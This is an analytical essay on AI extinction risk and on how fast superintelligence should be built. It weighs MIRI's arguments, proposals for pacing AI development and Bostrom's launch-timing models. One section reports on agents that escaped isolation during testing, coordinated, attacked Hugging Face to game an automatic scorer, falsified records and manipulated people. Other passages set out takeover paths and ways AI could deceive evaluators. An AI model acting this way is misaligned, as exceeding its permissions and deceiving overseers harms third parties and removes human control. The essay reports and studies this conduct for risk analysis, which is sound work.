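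A long middle period therefore helps only if failures during it are visible, limited and taken seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares say less about this period than about what follows it. A Lawfare review of their book identifies three questions the book leaves open, including what will happen before the first superhuman system. But MIRI does make one testable prediction. It expects the first systems that try to deceive their evaluators to do it badly, so some should get caught.

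### Would a superintelligence seek power, and would it win?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. People have such a drive because they evolved as social animals, and in LeCun's view a machine would have it only if someone built it in.

LeCun's objection defeats the popular picture of a machine with human ambitions, but not MIRI's argument. MIRI agreed with much of the objection years ago. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) states that there is no reason to expect a "lust for power" in machines that do not share human evolution. By the same reasoning, machines would not automatically acquire fairness or compassion. But nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a machine could compete with people for them without wanting to dominate.

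A better objection is that not every goal is open-ended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that the value of extra resources to a system depends on its objective and constraints, so a capable AI need not seek power or resist intervention. A system whose goal is to finish one report by noon gains little from controlling the world's electricity supply. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks people could design superintelligence to be humble and cautious. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that there is a significant chance of extinction, but not that it is nearly certain. MIRI would reply that nobody knows how to reliably give an AI such a character. It also expects companies to prefer systems that pursue long-term objectives relentlessly, because they are more useful.

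The claim that the more capable side wins is also open to doubt. The physicist Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that writers on AI extinction spend tens of thousands of words on how a machine might get the wrong goals and a few vague paragraphs on how it would kill everyone. Kaveh thinks they treat the physical world too much like a chessboard, where the better player wins even if nobody can say how. Moving enough material to build a machine civilization takes a long time, and it would be hard to prepare a worldwide attack unnoticed. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people live in many places and circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster might leave survivors who could recover.

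These objections are strong against stories in which the end comes in a few days, but weaker if the machine can wait. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself indispensable or undetectable first, and to prepare several attacks, only one of which has to succeed. People might even build the factories and robots it needs because they expect to profit from them. MIRI thinks that once the superintelligence had machines that multiplied quickly, their waste products and heat could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. Freitas expected heat to slow replicators, partly because his replicators had to keep the living things they fed on from boiling. Machines with another source of energy and materials, if anyone could build them, would not have that problem.

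### Misbehaviour in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt learned from six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

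Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the automatic scorer, which they wrongly expected to check how they had obtained those answers. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, an early account in The Decoder, had described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own results but might help the group. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained records that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests.

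This is good evidence for MIRI's claim that capable systems work persistently around obstacles, including people's instructions, because the agents were clearly told to use only one intended method on each task. It is much weaker evidence for strange, long-term goals, since getting a high score is close to what training rewards. One reader of Cotra's later essay suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks. MIRI could accept that reading, because its argument needs only a machine that pursues an unintended goal and treats people as obstacles. But extinction would also require a goal that gave the machine a reason to keep gaining power after the test, and nobody has shown that these agents had one.

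In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. She had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, but found hundreds cooperating on projects that outlasted individual agents. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. Such agents might then influence the training of their successors and gradually gain control of the company, while governments and armies come to depend on its systems. The 50 percent is her impression of how far behaviour has moved, not a measurement, and the later stages of this path have no precedent. The agents made little effort to hide from people, but Cotra worries that future ones will try harder, and that there may not be another warning this clear.

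Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. They had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and used a model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary products misbehave. This does little to reassure MIRI, which expects the danger to come from the most advanced systems, whether or not companies have released them.

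The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Amodei writes that similar but less severe ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien write that the agents in the Anthropic case manipulated people. Wijk and colleagues, citing a presentation by OpenAI, note that the company's agents had been using forbidden message boards during training since May. The falsified records that investigators found in the July transcripts were easy to spot, which fits MIRI's prediction that early deception would be clumsy enough for people to catch. However, subtler falsification may have escaped the investigators. The incidents also fit the view of Barnett and colleagues, who named cheating for reward as one of the most plausible risks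 because existing systems already did it.

Yudkowsky and Amodei both took the summer's events as a serious warning, but they support different policies. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe swarms of agents that chose leaders, pressured one another and made sacrifices for the group. Amodei thinks a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused catastrophic damage, and concludes that companies should slow down and fix the problem. None of the incidents tests whether a superintelligence could defeat humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki write that evidence for one step "does not automatically support the entire pathway".

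Ordinary use of AI is evidence against this view. Barnett and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could just as well suspect a coworker who brings cookies of planning to poison the office, and that such suspicion is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. Their comparison has been less reassuring since July, because the agents' written reasoning is specific evidence that they would knowingly break rules, though not that they wanted to harm anyone.

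## The view that speed itself is the danger

People who hold this view agree with MIRI that superhuman AI could kill everyone, but they think researchers might make it safe within years rather than generations if capabilities don't grow too fast in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build the machines, and that building them carefully takes time. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

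The worry is older than computers. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), quotes Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1872 that he feared none of the existing machines, only "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different". Butler proposed destroying the more advanced machines, whereas most people who share his worry today want to slow development.

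People who hold this view give three reasons: safety research needs time, institutions react slowly, and society learns about a technology's dangers partly by using it. Each could be right even if the other two were wrong.

### Safety research needs time

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suppose for simplicity that a race doubles the speed of AI development at every point. Researchers then have half as long to study each generation of AI and use it as an assistant before a better one replaces it, so they make less progress on safety per generation. This shortfall adds up, so the faster path is riskier if more capable systems are also more dangerous.

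A common objection is that safety research advances only when AI does, so slowing one would slow the other. Researchers need powerful systems to study, and better systems can do more of the research themselves. One reply, based on the doubling argument, is that slower development delays the best assistants but gives researchers longer to work with each generation. Suppose safety researchers get 10 useful results a month with the help of one generation of AI, 20 with the next and 40 with the one after that. If each generation lasts four months, they have 280 results before the fourth generation arrives, compared with 140 if each lasts two months.

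Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that they hold everything else equal, including the staff and computing power that safety teams have at either speed. They expect a race to leave safety teams with less, because companies would move people and AI systems to capability research. But a race might attract so much investment that safety teams grow.

The argument also depends on safety results remaining useful for later generations. If each new generation made earlier safety work obsolete, only the time spent with the last generation before the danger point would matter, and slowing down earlier would gain little.

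The cause of the speed also matters. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If AI helped safety researchers equally, they would get as much done per generation of models as before. The doubling argument therefore applies to speed from automated research only if AI speeds up capability research more than safety research. It is stronger against speed that comes from spending more and skipping precautions.

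A race would also make much safety research less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay within the range its developers know how to handle. Safety research widens that range, and testing shows how close a system is to its limit. But finding that a system is too dangerous doesn't protect anyone if the developers feel unable to stop. Methods for controlling AI that might be misaligned also depend on developers being able to stop, since most of the researchers working on these methods expect them to fail above some level of capability.

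### Institutions react slowly

Even a complete solution to alignment would leave dangers that technical work cannot remove. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and alignment prevents only one of them, a takeover by misaligned machines. A small group could still use obedient AI to seize power. A country might attack a rival to stop it from developing advanced AI first. A rapid series of disruptions could weaken society until it collapsed, or competition could push people to hand over control to AI little by little. Preventing these takes laws, treaties and changes in habits, and people can speed those up only so much. A race makes this harder because it rewards secrecy, which hinders the public debate needed.

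Trouble can start when important changes in AI come into use faster than people can assess them and respond. Sienicki and Sienicki write this as τ_capability < τ_response, where τ_capability is the typical interval between such changes and τ_response is the time people need to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. If an important new model comes out every two months and a response takes six, the response to the first model is ready only when the fourth comes out.

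The two authors warn that this inequality does not show that safeguards are failing, because existing restrictions may already cover the new models, or developers may hold a model back until the response is ready. They worry when developers repeatedly deploy changes that nobody has had time to assess. That can happen without an intelligence explosion, since even steady progress can outpace a slow institution.

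Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act. But acting early is also difficult, because people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem he connects with the Collingridge dilemma. Anthropic at first supported only transparency rules, because nobody knew exactly which risks a stricter law should target. By mid-2026 Amodei wanted mandatory testing of the most powerful models and wanted the government to have the power to block them. Slower development would give lawmakers more time to act after the dangers become clear and before it is too late.

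Governments can sometimes act quickly, however. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, reports that the United States government spent two months in the summer of 2026 restricting the most advanced models. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. But the government did this with few rules and little transparency. A government can evidently react within weeks if it is willing to improvise, but that does not mean it has a considered policy ready.

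Those who favour a race reply that the first country to build AGI could dominate all the others, so a country that slows down risks being ruled by its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough for this. They also point out that rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. They rank the possible outcomes for two countries by giving each a score:

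| | Rival does not race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country does not race | 3 each | 0 for the country, 4 for the rival |
| Country races | 4 for the country, 0 for the rival | 1 each |

Supporters of racing would put 2 in the last box, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower it to 1 to reflect the dangers of speed. The lower score gives both countries a stronger reason to slow down together, but each still does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a country can influence its rival's choice through cooperation and deterrence. They are unsure what it should do if it is certain that the rival will race.

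### Learning by using the technology

Koh and Sanguanmoo at first leave protective work aside and ask how fast a technology should grow when nobody knows whether it is dangerous. People learn by doing, as they develop and deploy it, and by waiting, since some side effects take years to appear. Learning by doing is risky because people may be unable to withdraw a technology once it is in use, while waiting delays the benefits.

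In their model, a technology is either good or bad. A firm decides how far to scale it up and can never scale it back. The more the firm scales it up, the more society gains if the technology is good and the more it loses if the technology is bad. The firm is more willing to gamble than society is, because it does not bear all the harm or because it gets an outsized share of the gains.

For example, suppose a new technology has a 40 percent chance of benefiting society by 10 and a 60 percent chance of harming it by 10. Society would lose 2 on average, since 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. A firm that receives all of the benefit but bears only half of the harm would gain 1 on average, so it would go ahead.

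The firm may also know things that the regulator does not. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator can handle this with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may have scaled up the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if the decision were its alone, and moves it as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and chooses freely.

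Their first theorem is that no other policy has a better worst case, across all the information and appetites for risk that the model allows the firm to have. If the firm knows nothing extra, no policy can beat the regulator's own best path. If it knows more, it can only go slower than the cap, and it will do so only if it has seen bad news or thinks bad news may be coming. Because the firm is more willing to gamble than society is, any news that makes it hold back is bad enough that society would want it to. In the example, suppose the firm privately learns that the chance of a good technology is only 20 percent. It holds back because going ahead would lose it 2 on average, and this spares society an average loss of 6.

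The second theorem is that, among all policies with the same worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later have a reason to replace. It therefore works even if the regulator cannot commit to it in advance.

The theorems do not determine how low the limit should be, and a regulator who thought AI was probably safe would set a high one. Shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves wrote that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause had been premature, because later models had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

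The model also includes only one firm and no foreign rival. It is most useful when evidence of danger arrives before disaster. If the first clear sign were an AI that had already escaped control, as MIRI fears, learning by doing would come too late.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also explain how to add protective work to the model. A bad technology can then become good as people find ways to reduce its harms, though this gets harder the more the firm has scaled it up. Waiting therefore has a second benefit. A speed limit recalculated to include that benefit still has both of its advantages.

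### Differential technological development

People who worry about speed can still want some technologies to advance faster. In 2002 Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. He wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many countries could use it to attack. In biology, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, sensors and diagnostic tests, and to delay biological weapons as much as possible.

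This proposal is much less demanding than Joy's relinquishment. Bostrom doubted that people could permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential, but thought they could influence the order in which technologies arrive. The safety floor that Gan describes would be consistent with Bostrom's advice without slowing AI at all.

The same principle can also be a reason to hurry. Bostrom, for example, wanted superintelligence early so that it could provide defences against nanotechnology. Someone who worries more about AI than about nanotechnology would want nanotechnology first.

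It can be hard to speed up protection without speeding up the danger too. Training language models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and later helped make chatbots useful enough to sell to millions of people.

Anthropic's newest policy tries to give safety research a head start over capabilities research. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security researchers may use it immediately. Two weeks is a short head start, and The Straits Times notes that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. He says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

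### Who holds this view in 2026

Many of the people who build the most capable systems now accept at least part of the argument. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and later reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it.

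The signatories write that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems might then outgrow anyone's ability to understand or control them. They say companies, governments and society "may need the option to buy time". But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and no tools exist for slowing everyone down together. The signatories ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop them.

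The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now, and they do not specify what should trigger a slowdown or how large it should be. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Their personal comments differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants companies and countries to coordinate to slow what he calls a "deadly race", while another signatory warns that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse. The statement is good evidence that many well-informed people think speed may become dangerous, but weaker evidence that they think it already is, since signing committed nobody to slow down.

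In his September essay, Amodei goes further and says companies must slow down now. His first reason is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI does more and more of the work of building the next generation. His second is the Hugging Face incident. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each reason strengthens the other, because misaligned agents become a more urgent problem as they grow more capable.

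Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for other companies.
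2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Without the first step, nobody outside a company could tell whether it had really slowed down.

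The pacing Amodei calls for would not halt training or technical progress, and he expects progress to still seem fast. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of some other large AI companies soon joined his call. In the November sequel, Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to at least January.

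Amodei recognises that slowing AI development could delay medical cures. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

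## The view that delay costs more lives than it saves

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. If superintelligence could cure both, then each year of delay would mean the deaths of some 60 million people who might have lived for centuries. Some who want to move fast think the danger from AI is small. Others accept that it may be large, but argue that people who are going to die anyway have good reason to take the risk.

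### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which a healthy person has no reason to play. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation might kill the patient immediately or give them many more years in better health. Bostrom reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, writing that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because he thinks everyone alive today is already dying, as the patient is.

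He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence restored everyone to youthful health, people might die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year. They would then live for 1,400 years on average. If P is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

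(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any P below about 97 percent.

The result depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the limit on acceptable risk would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good. The calculation also compares only two choices, launching now or never launching. Humanity may be able to wait until launching is safer, as a patient can often wait for a safer operation.

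### How long to wait

During each year of waiting, a fraction m of the people now alive die and lose whatever superintelligence would have given them. Meanwhile, safety research lowers P. If P falls at a rate s per year, the chance of success, 1 − P, grows by sP, a proportional gain of sP/(1 − P). Waiting is worthwhile as long as this gain exceeds m, so the best time to launch is when

sP/(1 − P) = m, or equivalently P = m/(m + s).

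Binder (2021), whose model Bostrom cites, described this trade-off for humanity as a whole, replacing m with the risk of extinction from other causes.

For an individual, an average of 40 remaining years corresponds to m = 0.025. If s is 0.2, research removes about 18 percent of the remaining risk each year, and the best time to launch is when the risk falls to 11 percent. That takes 7.5 years from a starting risk of 50 percent. This rule ignores the value of the years people live before the launch. Bostrom's full formula includes them, but they are so few compared with 1,400 that the best launch date changes by less than two months.

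The rule gives these waiting times for other rates of safety progress:

| Yearly rate at which risk falls (s) | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 10% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 56% | none | none | 24 years |
| 0.05 | 33% | none | 8 years | 20 years |
| 0.1 | 20% | none | 9 years | 15 years |
| 0.2 | 11% | none | 7.5 years | 10.5 years |
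| 0.5 | 5% | 1.5 years | 5 years | 6 years |
| 1 | 2% | 1.4 years | 3 years | 3.6 years |

Unless the starting risk is very high, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If research hardly lowers the risk, waiting gains little, and if research lowers it quickly, a short wait is enough. Nobody knows the rate of safety progress, s, so the table can't determine a launch date.

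The value of m is probably too high for short delays. It treats everyone as equally likely to die in any year, whereas most people now alive will not die until they are old. In fact, 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.75 percent of the world's population per year. With m = 0.0075 and s = 0.2, it is best to launch when the risk falls below 4 percent, after 13 years instead of 7.5. (The true figure would be slightly lower, because the people now alive would be older by then and would die at a higher rate.)

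Individuals would also prefer different launch dates. By the same rule, someone with ten years left to live should want a launch after two years, at a risk of 33 percent. A child with 70 years left should want to wait ten years, until the risk is below 7 percent. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have reason to want an earlier launch, and that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should hurry more.

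One might object that people who have lived seventy years have already had a full life. Bostrom suspects this seems plausible mainly because old age now brings pain, weakness and loneliness. Even so, in a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

Many people also care less about benefits the further away they are. If they discount the future by 3 percent a year, the centuries after a successful launch count for much less, but the danger of dying soon counts for nearly as much as before. Under Bostrom's full formula, the wait in the example then grows from 7.7 years to 8.3. But if life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, the same discount rate shortens the wait to 5.8 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner. However good the new life might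 be, it would still be best to wait until the risk had fallen to about 22 percent.

### Longer lives and greater wealth

Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. To allow for this, Bostrom uses health economics studies, which suggest that people value a life of x years roughly in proportion to x^0.74. A life 35 times as long is then worth only about 14 times as much, and the 97 percent limit falls to about 93 percent.

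A more cautious attitude to risk could change the result completely. If each doubling of a person's remaining life were worth the same amount, immediate death would count as an infinite loss, and no risk of it would be acceptable. Hardly anyone is that cautious, since people accept small risks of death whenever they cross a road.

Economists who study wealth often find much less tolerance for risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asked how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year at a yearly risk of 1 percent, and people value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. If each doubling of consumption is worth the same amount (a risk aversion of 1 on economists' usual scale), the society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a total risk of 33 percent.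 If risk aversion is 2, so that extra wealth loses its value faster, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that when risk aversion is above 1, a planner should accept very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. But Jones found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also lowers their mortality. Longer life is therefore a much better reason than greater wealth to take a large risk, and the case for haste depends heavily on whether superintelligence would cure ageing.

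### Build it quickly, then pause

The example so far assumes that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks much of the improvement will come in a burst once AGI exists. Researchers can study only weaker systems until then, but afterwards they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps a year, slower progress for several years and very little after that.

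Suppose the risk is 20 percent when AGI first exists. Research lowers it at a yearly rate of 2 for three months, then 0.5 for a year, then 0.05. The risk falls to 12 percent after three months and 7 percent after fifteen. The best time to launch under the timing rule is after fifteen months, because further research would lower the risk too slowly to justify the deaths during the delay.

Bostrom's own advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios it is best to speed up the work before AGI, so that people reach the most productive period for safety research sooner. His calculations also often favour pauses of a few months to a few years.

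Amodei wants companies to slow down now, but his reasoning is not very different, since he thinks the productive period has already begun.

A weakness of the plan is that, in Bostrom's model, AI can cause a catastrophe only when people launch it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing. If a much more capable system could escape in the same way, part of the danger would come before or during the pause.

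Bostrom also considers what to do when nobody knows how risky a system is. If the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, the average estimate is 50 percent. If the system's chance of failing a safety test equals its risk of catastrophe, passing one test at the start would lower the estimate to about 20 percent, and failing would raise it to about 80. Developers would then do better to choose a policy than a fixed launch date, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. This works only if developers act on the results, and if a dangerous AI cannot recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

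### Shortening the dangerous period

Another argument for speed does not depend on curing ageing. If humanity is passing through a dangerous period, it might be safer to get through it quickly. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start from a model in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. In this model, faster progress reduces total risk because humanity spends less time at each level.

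For example, suppose that at the present pace people would spend a century at levels of technology that carry a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each year before reaching safer ones. The chance of catastrophe during that century would be 18 percent. If technology advanced twice as fast, the period would last 50 years and the chance would fall below 10 percent. If people instead stopped at a dangerous level, the risk would continue for ever and a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

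This simple model doesn't guarantee that safer levels exist, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect them. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to spend more on safety. Risk might then rise and later fall as technology advances, as pollution has been said to do. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

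Aschenbrenner had made the argument alone in 2020. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* quotes his summary that "it is growth that leads to safety", then questions whether this holds if the risk peaks high enough. It does in the simple model, because faster growth shortens the time spent at a high peak as much as at a low one. The height would matter if people could stop before the peak, at a level where the yearly risk was so low that a catastrophe would probably not come for many thousands of years.

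The argument is weaker for step risks, which do not shrink when people reach them sooner. It is also harder to apply to AI alone, because in the simple model every technology speeds up equally, including those that protect people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a case where protective measures improve with time, however fast other technology advances. Faster growth can then make catastrophe certain in a future that humanity might otherwise survive. People who fear the speed of AI think something like this is happening now, with capabilities growing faster than protective work.

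In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that superintelligence could reduce most risks other than its own, so delaying it would leave people exposed for longer to dangers such as engineered diseases and molecular nanotechnology. Delay tends to raise the total risk if AI is less risky than everything else combined, and to lower it if AI is riskier.

### The accelerationists

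Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible, and most of them think the danger is slight. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, made the case in a June 2023 essay and discussed it in a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). He argues that AI can greatly amplify human abilities, that fears of an existential catastrophe are misplaced, and that open markets rather than regulation should shape the technology's future.

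Andreessen can argue for speed without sharing Bostrom's willingness to accept risk. If the risk really is negligible, the timing rule favours an immediate launch for nearly any rate of safety progress. He therefore disagrees with those who want to slow down mostly about the size of the risk, and arguments about the value of longer lives do little to settle that disagreement.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, accepts a moderate existential risk but thinks never building superintelligence would be worse. On this account, AI progress depends on steady improvements in chips and on a huge rise in investment. Investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably end the boom, and restarting it would be difficult. A planned delay of two years might then become one of decades. Twenty extra years would be very costly by Bostrom's reckoning, because 39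 percent of the people now alive would die before the launch if m is 0.025. With m at 0.0075, the figure would be 14 percent.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's timing calculations use a person-affecting standard, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal standard also counts everyone who might be born later. It can reverse the conclusion, because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, while a delay would only postpone them.

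Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even a very long delay can be best by the impersonal standard if it lowers existential risk. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of that future. An extra percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth of it on average, as much as a delay of ten million years. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he also argued that giving a superintelligence motives friendly to humans is crucial, since it might become impossible to stop.

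In Binder's version of the timing rule, the best launch date depends heavily on the choice of standard. Suppose, as before, that safety improves at a rate of s = 0.2 and the starting risk is 50 percent. If other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, humanity does best to wait 23 years, by which time the risk of launching would be 0.5 percent. If the only other dangers were natural ones, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner put at less than one chance in 870,000 a year, the wait would be at least 57 years. These figures assume that safety research keeps improving at the same pace for decades, which Bostrom doubts.

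Even a little concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay. Suppose people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With m = 0.025 and s = 0.2, they could wait about 15 years instead of 7.5, and the risk at launch would fall from 11 percent to a little over 2 percent.

The paper dismayed the mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The paper's slogans favour haste, but Bostrom can always answer that he was only working out what follows from one moral standard. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing that analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for later, when it might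 come too late.

Replying to similar criticism in an online discussion of his paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting standard is correct or represents his overall view. He thinks it might be one part of a more complex morality, and that it is useful to examine the parts separately. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future, so this standard comes closer to how they decide.

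He is probably right about governments' spending, but people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to human extinction. The paper's conclusion also comes with no policy recommendation. That is a fair defence of the mathematics but a less convincing defence of the surgery analogy, which Bostrom presents as the appropriate way to think about superintelligence.

### Killing most people so that the rest live longer

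A reader of Bostrom's paper raised a different objection. Bostrom notes that P can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. His first calculation therefore gives the same value to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as to a plan that certainly kills 97 percent of people and lets the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find that plan monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the gamble even worse, because the plan leaves survivors who could have children.

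Bostrom answered that the 97 percent figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable, and that his later models add considerations the first one leaves out. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people and allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results were the same. Finally, he argued that the plan would give people drastically unequal lives, whereas in the gamble everyone shares the same fate.

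The reader replied that the later models also allow a launch when the risk is large. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and safety research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, life expectancy is highest with a launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 percent. The moral difference between killing and allowing death may also be smaller than Bostrom suggests, since launching a machine that might kill everyone is itself an act.

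Häggström doubts that most people want what Bostrom maximises in his calculations. He guesses that if people were asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in exchange for a life of a thousand years, most would reject the question rather than name even 1 percent. Bostrom thinks people's concern for their relatives largely cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one to save their parents and grandparents. Häggström objects that this leaves out concern for anyone not yet born.

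Several critics who discussed Bostrom's paper online also suggested preserving the brains of the dying, in the hope that later technology could revive them. If that worked, far fewer lives would be lost to delay. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods preserve brains well enough, but points out that hardly anyone uses them.

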